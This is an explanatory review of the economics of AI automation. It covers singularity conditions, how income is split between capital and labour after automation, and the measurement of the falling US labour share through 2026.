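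### The time each generation takes

All these models treat progress as continuous, so each improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test an AI system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

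If each generation takes at least a fixed amount of time, only finitely many can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the technology cannot become infinite by then, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed reaches 16 times its original level after three years and nine months and then doubles every three months. Growth from then on is exponential, at 16-fold a year, so speed never becomes infinite.

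Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time needed to develop each generation of AI. Developing a new method of making chips can take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that alone would probably soon stop producing gains. Ord suggests that growth could accelerate while AI shortens each generation, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and level off as the technology approaches its limits.

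This is a reason not to treat the simulated singularity in six years as a literal date. Davidson and colleagues' condition could still correctly predict a period of acceleration. But Ord also argues that measuring returns above one over a limited period cannot show that a singularity is coming, because returns could fall later. Returns that are below one today could also rise. Growth could be disruptive even if it isn't explosive. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human rate.

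## Whether explosive growth and a capital share near one go together

Explosive growth depends on how strongly each improvement in technology contributes to the next. The split of income between workers and capital depends on which tasks people still do and how much buyers spend on those tasks. An economy could therefore grow explosively while most of its income goes to workers, and it could also barely grow even if all of its income goes to capital.

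### Automating research, production or both

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review separates research from production and asks what happens when machines can readily replace people in each.

| Where machines replace people | Growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | About 2% a year per person, as in the industrial era | Roughly stable |
| Research only | Somewhat faster, or explosive if returns to research are high enough | Probably stays above zero |
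| Production only | Keeps accelerating but stays finite, or settles at a high rate if land is necessary | Falls towards zero |
| Both | Explosive in most versions | Falls towards zero |

If machines can do all the work of production, they can also build more machines. In the simplest case, total output is AK + BL, where AK is the machines' output and BL is the workers', and labour's share of income is BL/(AK + BL). If labour starts with 60 per cent of income, and the machines' output grows by 10 per cent a year while the workers' grows by 2 per cent, labour's share falls to about 3 per cent after 50 years.

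*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds a precedent in Britain's Industrial Revolution. Citing a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, it says that population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. It attributes this to coal replacing fuels that needed land to grow. Land's share of income fell as growth took off, much as labour's might if machines replaced workers. But the essay concedes that labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, so it may be harder to replace.

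If machines replace people only in research, firms still need workers to put the new ideas to use. Labour's share depends mainly on production, which is why Trammell and Korinek expect it to survive. The effect on growth depends on r, the returns to research, and n, the growth rate of the population:

growth with human researchers = r × n

growth with automated researchers = r/(1 − r) × n

Automation raises growth because a richer economy can buy more machine researchers. If r is one third, as Bloom's team estimated for the whole economy, a 1 per cent gain in technology pays for research that adds another third of a per cent, then a ninth, and so on. With the population growing at 1 per cent a year, automation raises growth from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek cite, put r at about 0.6 after allowing for a decline in average ability as more people became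 researchers. Laboratories could avoid that decline by copying their best AI, in which case automation would raise growth from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. That is a large increase, but explosive growth would need r above one.

Even with low returns, automating research could bring a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's capability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. With r at one third, a lasting tenfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology about twice as productive, without necessarily changing labour's share of income.

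### The weight of AI research in national income

The national capital share is an average across sectors, weighted by how much income each sector earns:

national capital share = sum of (sector's share of income × sector's capital share)

Suppose AI research earns 1 per cent of national income, and capital receives half of that and 40 per cent of all other income. Capital's share of national income is then 40.1 per cent. If AI takes over all the research and capital receives all of the sector's income, the national share rises to 40.6 per cent.

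A fully automated AI sector would have to earn 17 per cent of all income to raise capital's share of national income to 50 per cent by its size alone, and 83 per cent to raise it to 90 per cent. By comparison, Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2 per cent of GDP.

A laboratory without staff would also pay wages indirectly, through its suppliers. If it spent 60 per cent of its budget on chips and electricity, and 30 per cent of that went to its suppliers' wages, 18 per cent of its budget would still reach workers. *Explosive growth from substitution* therefore addresses both how large the AI sector can become and how little labour its whole supply chain can use, from chip design to power generation. According to the essay, many people track the sector's growth, but nobody has seriously estimated the labour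 share of its supply chain.

### Explosive growth with a modest capital share

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles earns a fixed fraction α of the income from production. The rest pays for tasks that either people or AI can do. If AI does a fraction f of those tasks,

capital share in production = α + f × (1 − α)

If AI does the same fraction of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is an f of 13.3 per cent. At that threshold, with α at 0.4, capital's share is 48 per cent. In the scenario that reaches a singularity in about six years, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of production tasks, so capital's share is 43 per cent. Workers would still receive more than half of the income from production as output approached infinity, so their pay would grow explosively too.

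These figures hold only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is exactly one, so that each task keeps its share of spending however cheap AI makes it. The table starts from the 48 per cent case and raises the ratio of AI workers to people 100-fold, without giving AI workers any new tasks.

| ε | AI's share of spending on tasks | Capital share in production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 40% |
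| 1 | 13.3% | 48% |
| 2 | 61% | 76% |

When ε is below one, growth can remain explosive only if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. This automation also stops AI's share of income from shrinking towards zero, but it needn't push the share towards 100 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti found such a case in simulations with ε at 0.3, which makes tasks strong complements. In their baseline, machines take over a growing fraction of tasks but never all of them, and capital's share settles at about 36 per cent. They ran the model with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, their estimate for American business since 1950, and again with a gap of 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

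At the slower speed, 1 per cent more output funds enough research and machinery to raise output per person by a further 0.95 per cent. Growth rises slowly towards a long-run rate of 19 per cent a year, reaching 2.5 per cent by 2075. At the faster speed, the further gain is 2.06 per cent, and income becomes infinite before 2060. Capital's share is about the same in both simulations, so we cannot use it to tell which economy is heading for a singularity.

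Jones and Tonetti also changed what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually take over all of them, capital's share reaches 100 per cent and growth explodes. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share falls to zero and growth slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. At the slower speed, these growth paths are indistinguishable from the baseline for about 75 years. Early growth figures would therefore be little help in predicting the final division of income.

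Trammell and Korinek describe another way for rapid growth to leave labour's share intact. Suppose machines can build machines without human help, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them. If machines receive a third of the income from consumer goods and their number grows by 30 per cent a year, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year and people keep the other two-thirds of the income. If the machines also become better at copying themselves, consumption growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies on an elasticity of exactly one. With a higher elasticity, labour's share would fall, and with a lower one, the shortage of labour would hold back consumption.

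### An all-capital economy that grows slowly

Now consider an economy in which machines do everything. Each year it produces output worth 0.3 of its capital stock, its owners invest 25 per cent of that output, and 5 per cent of the stock wears out. Then

growth = 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent a year

Capital receives all the income, yet the economy grows at an ordinary pace. To reach 20 per cent a year with the same machines, the owners would have to invest 83 per cent of output. Replacing workers stops a scarce workforce from limiting growth, but growth still depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines and how much of their output the owners reinvest.

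Steady technical progress would put this economy on a "Type I" path, in which growth keeps accelerating but remains finite at every date. If the output of each machine rose by 1 per cent a year, growth would start at 3.5 per cent and pass 20 per cent after nearly 120 years. Output could become infinite in finite time only if technical progress also sped up as the economy grew, which automated research might achieve.

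A shortage of natural resources could also produce a capital share near one without explosive growth. If production needed a fixed resource that nothing could replace, growth would eventually depend on finding ways to use less of it, and nearly all income would go to the resource's owners. The capital share, which includes rents, would be close to 100 per cent, but the owners of machines would receive almost none of it. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 per cent, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

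### Data that produce both outcomes

In *Data-Driven Automation*, one process leads to both explosive growth and a capital share of one. Every time people or machines do a task, they generate data that make machines better at it. Machine productivity in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the stock of data and η is between zero and one. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by 15 per cent. Firms replace workers with machines once the machines are cheaper, so workers gradually produce the data that lead to their own replacement.

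First suppose the number of machines, K, is fixed. If ε is below 1/η, which is 5 in this example, machines eventually take over practically every task and capital's share tends to 100 per cent. Once they do nearly all the work, output is roughly K × D^η, and since each unit of output adds a unit of data,

dD/dt = K × D^η

The exponent is below one, so growth fades toward zero. With η at 0.2, output eventually rises only with the fourth root of time, so each doubling of output multiplies the time elapsed since the process began by 16. The fraction of tasks left to people shrinks just as slowly, but capital's share still approaches one.

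Now let owners invest a fraction s of output in new machines. Each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital, so if machines don't wear out, K ends up close to s × D. Substituting this into the equation gives

dD/dt = s × D^(1+η)

The exponent is now above one, so output and the stock of data both become infinite in finite time. The paper reaches the same result when machines wear out and households choose how much to save, although it simplifies by assuming that all tasks are alike. Data and capital reinforce each other, and the same data extend automation to the remaining tasks.

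Capital's share can approach 100 per cent even without full automation. Machines concentrate on the tasks they do best and never take over the rest if ε is above 1/η, tasks differ enough, and data from one task don't help with others. Buyers then shift their spending towards what machines make cheaply, so labour's share tends to zero while wages rise without limit. If data from each task do help with the others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over every task, whatever the value of ε.

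This model supports a link between explosive growth and a high capital share. The link comes from machines learning to do ordinary production, and automated AI research plays no part in it. It depends on strong assumptions, including that data never lose their value, that all producers share them freely, and that with enough data machines can reach any level of productivity at every task. The paper calls it a "substantial" assumption that a machine's economic productivity rises in step with the fall in its statistical error. If machines stopped improving at some necessary tasks while people remained cheaper, automation could remain incomplete.

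### From automated training to a capital share of one

Automated training can push the national capital share towards one only if AI first becomes able to do most of the work in the wider economy, including physical work. Trammell and Korinek think faster research would bring machines that can do this work sooner, since such machines are possible in principle. On their view, automating only research would produce a temporary burst of growth, but that burst could become permanent by hastening the automation of production. This is a reasonable expectation about the direction of change, but it leaves the timing open. AI that excels at training models might still need years of physical trials to produce a cheap and reliable robot.

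Those machines must also cost less than the workers they replace. Explosive growth would itself help here, because wages rise with output as long as labour keeps its share. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start to build machine workers when

equipment per worker > cost of a machine worker × α/(1 − α)

where α is equipment's share of income. If α is 0.4, a machine worker that costs $1 million becomes profitable once there is about $670,000 of equipment per person. One that costs $100 million becomes profitable at about $67 million per person, a level that an explosively growing economy would soon reach if the explosion lasted. The combination of explosive growth and a 48 per cent capital share might therefore be temporary, unless there are tasks that no machine can do at any price.

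Finally, spending on the work people still do must shrink relative to total income. Cheaper machines are enough if tasks are substitutes, but if tasks are complements, automation has to lower labour's share faster than falling machine prices raise it. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, people keep about 64 per cent of income while doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks, so automating almost every task may not be enough. Labour could also keep a share if buyers prefer people for some work that machines could do.

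## Whether labour's share would fall to zero after full automation

Labour keeps a large share of income in Jones and Tonetti's baseline because people still do a few essential tasks. In most growth models, labour's share would fall towards zero if machines could do those tasks too. The argument has four premises:

- Machines can do every task that people do.
- The number of machines can grow without limit.
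- Owners keep saving and investing enough to make it grow.
- Buyers do not care whether a person or a machine does the work.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) call an economy fully automated when machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. They conclude that capital's share of income would then rise to 100 per cent. Under these conditions a worker earns what it would cost to have a machine do the same work, and people become an ever smaller part of the combined workforce of people and machines. People might still work, and their wages could be very high.

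### Why machines would take over all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. For physical work, "computing" includes the energy and equipment that the computers control. He assumes the total supply of computing grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if endless growth in output requires people or machines to do ever more of it, or its price to rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the quantity and price of that work stay bounded. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

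Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. For example, if people did all the maintenance at power stations, an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable as computing expanded, until firms found it cheaper to use AGI instead.

This need not contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. When one country is far larger than the other, it usually makes both goods because its small partner cannot supply enough of either, and AGI would be in the position of the large country.

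People may keep some supplementary work, but only because their wages are lower than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Wages stay that low because so many people are available to do the work.

### How the cost of computing caps wages

If all work is a bottleneck, output in Restrepo's model eventually becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing, H is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker's wage is A multiplied by the computing needed to replace that worker, and

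labour share = H / (Q + H)

Suppose there are 100 workers and replacing each would take one unit of computing. With 100 units of computing, labour receives half of all income. With 9,900 units, labour receives 1 per cent, although the wage is the same.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, and that they might one day perform 10⁵⁴. If they did, labour's share would be too small to measure. But by these estimates, 8 billion brains still perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as all computers. For labour's share to fall to 10 per cent, computing would have to grow at least 720,000-fold. At 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the stock of AI chips, that would take 11 to 15 years. Better software could shorten this time by reducing the computing needed to replace a worker.

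It is uncertain whether computing can keep growing at such a pace. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the year 2000 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The kinds of chips that run AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If they stopped improving, more computing would require proportionally more spending.

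### Whether owners keep adding machines

Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. In practice, that growth depends on investment, and labour keeps a share of income if investment stops. With 100 workers and computing fixed at 300 units, labour's share would stay at 25 per cent, even though machines could replace every worker.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel published in Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that labour's share can reach zero in only two ways. Either capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour, which makes labour worthless, or capital grows without limit. But the first way depends on the second. In Restrepo's model, computing is a perfect substitute for labour, yet each worker still earns what it would cost to replace them with computing. Labour's share vanishes only because the amount of computing keeps growing.

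Albrecht's objection to unlimited growth is stronger. Savers pay for new machines only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting to consume. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, a machine must earn 33 per cent of its price every year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. Albrecht therefore considers a labour share of zero an extreme case, and thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to infer it from the ease of substituting capital for labour.

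Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the same condition with a lower hurdle. In their simulations, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year after full automation, and the hurdle is 14 per cent, of which 10 per cent is for depreciation and 4 per cent for waiting. The economy then grows at half the difference, or 18 per cent a year. With Albrecht's hurdle of 33 per cent, it would still grow at 8.5 per cent. A high hurdle slows accumulation but stops it only if the return on machines is low or falls as they multiply.

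Much of the 30 per cent depreciation comes from obsolescence, which also makes new machines a better investment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $25 a year. Its 25 per cent return is below the return investors require, so nobody buys it. If an equally good machine costs $70 the next year and still earns $25, its return is 36 per cent, and investment resumes. Falling prices therefore cannot prevent accumulation for ever unless the machines' earnings also fall. They would fall if land or energy ran short, or if buyers had little use for more of what machines make.

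Investment also needs a source of funds. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without workers' savings. They treat AI as artificial labour, which does the work of people but which its owners can accumulate like capital. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

saving from capital income + saving from AI income ≥ investment needed to maintain the machines and extend automation

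In a hypothetical economy, workers earn 60, owners of ordinary capital 30 and owners of AI 10. Workers save 10 per cent of their income and owners save 40 per cent. If automation needs investment of 20, the owners' savings cover only 16, and the other 4 must come from the workers' savings of 6. If further automation then raises AI's income from 10 to 25 but lowers total output from 100 to 98, the owners save 22 and can fund the investment alone. Automation can therefore become financially self-sustaining even while it reduces output, because it moves income to people who save more of it. Before this breakaway, automation still depends on workers' savings, so cutting their incomes too quickly could remove part of its funding.

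Breakaway alone does not determine what happens to labour income. In Edhan and Hellman's model, as in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI hurts workers only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above a threshold, which is about 3 when ordinary capital earns a third of income. Labour income can also stay above zero as automation approaches 100 per cent, provided AI makes people productive enough in the remaining tasks. But if labour income stays constant while total output grows for ever, labour's share keeps shrinking.

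### Whether buyers want people to do the work

Some services, such as a concert by human musicians, require people by definition, however well robots perform. Restrepo treats the human touch as something that takes extra computing to replicate. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, tireless and perfectly informed about its client, and doubts that many clients would still insist on a person. Thompson and colleagues respond that perhaps no amount of computing could replace athletes, because the human struggle is much of what spectators pay for.

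In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labour's share high. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-made goods, and suppose that

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so people could live well without any human-made goods. But the supply of machine-made goods can grow, while the supply of human work cannot. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit of each good, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human-made ones. The table holds L at 1.

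| Machine-made goods per person | Price of a machine-made good, relative to a human-made one | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

Labour's share rises whenever the price of machine-made goods falls by a larger percentage than their quantity rises. Formally, the elasticity of their marginal utility must be greater than one:

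−K × u″(K) / u′(K) > 1

where u(K) is the satisfaction from machine-made goods, u′ is the satisfaction from one more unit, and u″ is the rate at which u′ changes. In this example the left side equals K, so labour's share starts to rise once K passes 1. If satisfaction were the logarithm of K, the left side would always be exactly one and labour's share would stay constant. If satisfaction has an upper limit, as here, the price of machine-made goods eventually falls faster than their quantity grows.

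Human work is also a luxury in this example, meaning that richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on it. In the row with five machine-made goods per person, if the average budget is set at 1, a human-made good costs about 0.5 and a machine-made one about 0.1. Anyone with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods. The average person spends 52 per cent on human work, and a very rich person about five-sixths. Most growth models exclude this effect by assuming that people divide their spending the same way at every income. Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo's model on similar grounds, citing evidence that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer.

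Governments and voters could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible.

Despite his own example, Trammell expects labour's share to approach zero. One reason is that enjoying human work takes time. Suppose a person spends a fraction L of the day on human-made entertainment and the rest on machine-made entertainment of quality N:

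satisfaction = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L

If N × (1 − e^(−K)) is greater than one, an hour with the machines is always better, and the person would not take a concert ticket even if it were free. Similarly, he argues, rich passengers who prefer a driverless taxi would not switch to one with a driver even for a free ride.

His second reason is that inventors keep finding new things for capital to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today as rivals introduced new drinks. If AI keeps inventing goods that people want, satisfaction from machine-made goods may never reach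 a limit.

Some people may also never have enough of certain machine-made goods, such as extra years of life. Military spending could also grow without limit if the larger army always won. If even one such good came to dominate spending, labour's share would fall to zero. Rich people competing for status might buy human services because those services are scarce, but they might equally compete to own the most capital.

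The comparison with soda is weakest where buyers care who does the work. People spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers play, although the computers play better. But the survival of such markets doesn't show that they can support a large part of the economy. Trammell puts wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation at less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Those wages alone would have to grow about 17-fold relative to GDP to reach a tenth of income, though people might also want humans to do some teaching and care. Even then, a few stars could earn most of the money, leaving typical workers with almost none of the nation's income.

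### Income from land, energy and minerals

The income that labour loses could go to the owners of natural resources rather than the owners of machines. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of world income to stay low for a long time but eventually to approach 100 per cent if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, to their model and let it earn a tenth of income. After full automation,

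output = A × (machines + people)^0.9 × resource^0.1

Each extra machine now adds less than the one before, because the machines all share the same resource. Owners therefore stop adding machines when the return falls to the hurdle, as Albrecht predicted. The table uses their value of A, 0.5, and assumes one unit of the resource per person. Each machine does one person's work and costs one unit of output.

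| Hurdle rate | Machines per person | Wage | Resource income per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines yet | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 33% | 21 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 4% |
| 24% | 536 | 0.24 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 14% | 118,000 | 0.14 | 1,800 | 0.0008% |

A scarce resource keeps labour's share above zero but leaves workers worse off. Machines compete with them for the resource, and the wage falls until it equals what a machine earns. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, producers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages then rise for ever unless a resource is fixed, in which case they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine.

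The resource's share might also change. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models buyers who divide whatever they don't spend on automated goods in fixed proportions between a scarce resource and everything else, so the resource's rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls. If those goods halve in price and people buy 50 per cent more of them, spending on them falls by a quarter and rents rise. If people instead buy three times as much, spending rises by half and rents fall.

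For rents to rise in Song's model when everyone is alike, the value of additional automated goods must fall faster than their quantity grows. This is also Trammell's condition for a rising labour share. If buyers do tire of what machines make, human performers will have to compete for the money no longer spent on it with landowners and with owners of historic objects, patents and other things that nobody can copy.

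### The level of wages

Labour's share could fall to zero without wages falling. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher with AGI than without it. If 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods as workers did before it, each would earn the old average wage, assuming constant returns to scale. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they add the most, so moving them cannot raise total output. They must therefore have been adding at least that wage before they moved.

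The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AGI economy for these resources. This is why wages fall in the table. But the sum of wages and resource income rises, from 0.50 per person without machines to 1.14 when the hurdle is 33 per cent. Restrepo shows that this holds generally in a competitive economy, so workers who owned enough of the land would still gain from AGI.

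The comparison is also with an economy that has no automation at all. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from a move to full automation from where the economy is today. Partial automation can make workers scarce and valuable, and full automation removes that scarcity. In Korinek and Suh's model this happens when

automated tasks / remaining tasks = machines / workers

With ten machines per worker, a worker earns no more than a machine once machines can do ten of every eleven tasks, or about 91 per cent. If tasks are strong complements, wages rise steeply until about 83 per cent of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85 per cent as automation approaches 91 per cent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation from today's level would raise average wages while lowering labour's share. Both findings could be right, because wages could rise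 from today's level before they eventually fall.

How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily and each occupation adjusts gradually. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, wages in an occupation drop abruptly once AI can do the last task that only people in that occupation could do.

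Average pay can also rise while jobs disappear. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If every job has five such tasks, spread at random, and machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, 41 per cent of jobs still need a person. Pay in those jobs could rise even as total labour income falls.

### Who owns the capital

Even with a capital share of 100 per cent, incomes could be completely equal if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Ownership is now very unequal. Trammell and Patel compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half own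 1 per cent. Real estate makes up about half of this poorer group's wealth, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year, but one reinvests 80 per cent of its income and the other 60 per cent. After a century the first is about 6.5 times as rich as the second. They argue that in the past, accumulation by the rich also raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which limited inequality, and that full automation would end this effect. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive.

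Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a progressive worldwide tax on capital, while accepting that it would slow growth. Albrecht objects that savers would respond by building fewer machines, which would lower wages. That objection applies as long as extra machines make workers more productive. In Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy, extra machines no longer have this effect, because the wage depends on the computing needed to replace a worker, regardless of how much computing exists. Taxing capital in that economy would slow growth without reducing wages.

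## Whether labour's share has been falling

Models in which machines take over most work predict that labour's share of income will fall. In the United States it is already at its lowest level since the official quarterly series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the bureau's figure for the third quarter was 52.7 per cent. The size of the fall depends heavily on how statisticians divide income between work and ownership, and labour's share may not have fallen in many other rich countries.

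### The American record

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the bureau's series from 1947. The share peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. According to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001 and fell faster after the pandemic. He said the past year's drop was particularly steep.

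The size of the fall in labour's share depends heavily on the starting point. The share is more than 13 percentage points below its 1960 peak and about 7 points below the bottom of Barr's post-war range. Most of the decline came after 2000, so a straight line from 1960 to today would misrepresent the first four decades, when the share moved up and down without falling far.

Quarterly figures also change after publication. In January 2026, *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. A few months later Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026 and called that the lowest ever, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics must have raised its earlier estimate. By August the first-quarter figure had come down to 53.7 per cent.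 The bureau first put the second-quarter figure at 52.9 per cent, then lowered it to 52.8 per cent a month later.

The fall between the first two quarters of 2026 was therefore 1.2 points on first estimates and 0.9 on revised ones. Subtracting the revised second-quarter figure from the original first-quarter one would exaggerate the fall. The further drop to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter is too small to be meaningful, especially as the bureau has revised second-quarter pay again since September. The change over a full year is clearer. Scheid (2026) reports a share of 55.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, more than a point above the higher of the two estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

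Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the sudden drop in the spring of 2026. Dividing total pay by the value of output gives

labour share = unit labour cost / price of output

where unit labour cost is the pay that goes into one unit of output. In the second quarter, unit labour costs in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 1.2 per cent, while the price of output rose at 7.4 per cent. The gap of 6.2 per cent a year is about 1.5 per cent over one quarter, enough to take the share from 53.7 to about 52.9 per cent.

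Such a drop could partly reverse if pay caught up with prices. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. In the third quarter hourly pay rose slightly faster than consumer prices, but productivity rose much faster, and labour's share did not recover.

### How the bureau builds the figure

Newspapers often call the series labour's share of national income, but it covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 per cent of American GDP in 2025. The bureau calculates

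labour share = (employees' pay + proprietors' hours × employees' average hourly pay) / output of nonfarm businesses

Pay includes wages, benefits and the employer's payroll taxes. Proprietors are people who own unincorporated businesses and work in them. The bureau leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves.

Leaving out government and housing makes the series a better guide to automation. National accountants value most government services at what they cost to provide, and this method makes labour's share there high. They also credit owner-occupiers with a rent that involves almost no work, which makes labour's share in housing low. If people moved to more expensive houses, labour's share of the whole economy would fall even though no firm had replaced a worker.

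### Self-employed people and owners who manage their firms

Nobody can observe how much of a proprietor's income is a reward for work. A dentist who owns her practice, for example, might work 2,000 hours a year and earn $200,000. If employees earn an average of $45 an hour, the bureau counts $90,000 of her income as labour income and the other $110,000 as capital income. If she sells the practice and keeps doing the same work for a salary of $200,000, the bureau counts all of it as labour income.

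Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin examined this method in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) and concluded that about a third of the decline in the published share was an artefact of how the bureau estimated proprietors' pay. The other two-thirds or so still needed explaining, and their data ended before the latest falls.

For incorporated businesses, the bureau makes no estimate and counts only the salary the firm records. The dentist can reduce her tax bill by incorporating, paying herself $80,000 and taking the other $120,000 as profit. The accounts then count only the $80,000 as pay. econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, describes research that attributes about a third of the decline in labour's share to relabelling pay as profit in this way. Most of the missing pay is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owners and the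 workers are often the same people.

Counting only employees' pay avoids guessing what proprietors' work is worth. According to Angelo's *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year* (2026), employees' wages and benefits fell from 58 per cent of gross domestic income (all income earned in producing GDP) in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

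This measure is biased over long periods because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their work. It therefore rises whenever a farmer or shopkeeper takes a job. A much larger proportion of Americans worked for themselves in 1929 than do now, so a similar percentage then meant a larger total share for labour. The comparison with 1980 is more reliable than the one with 1929.

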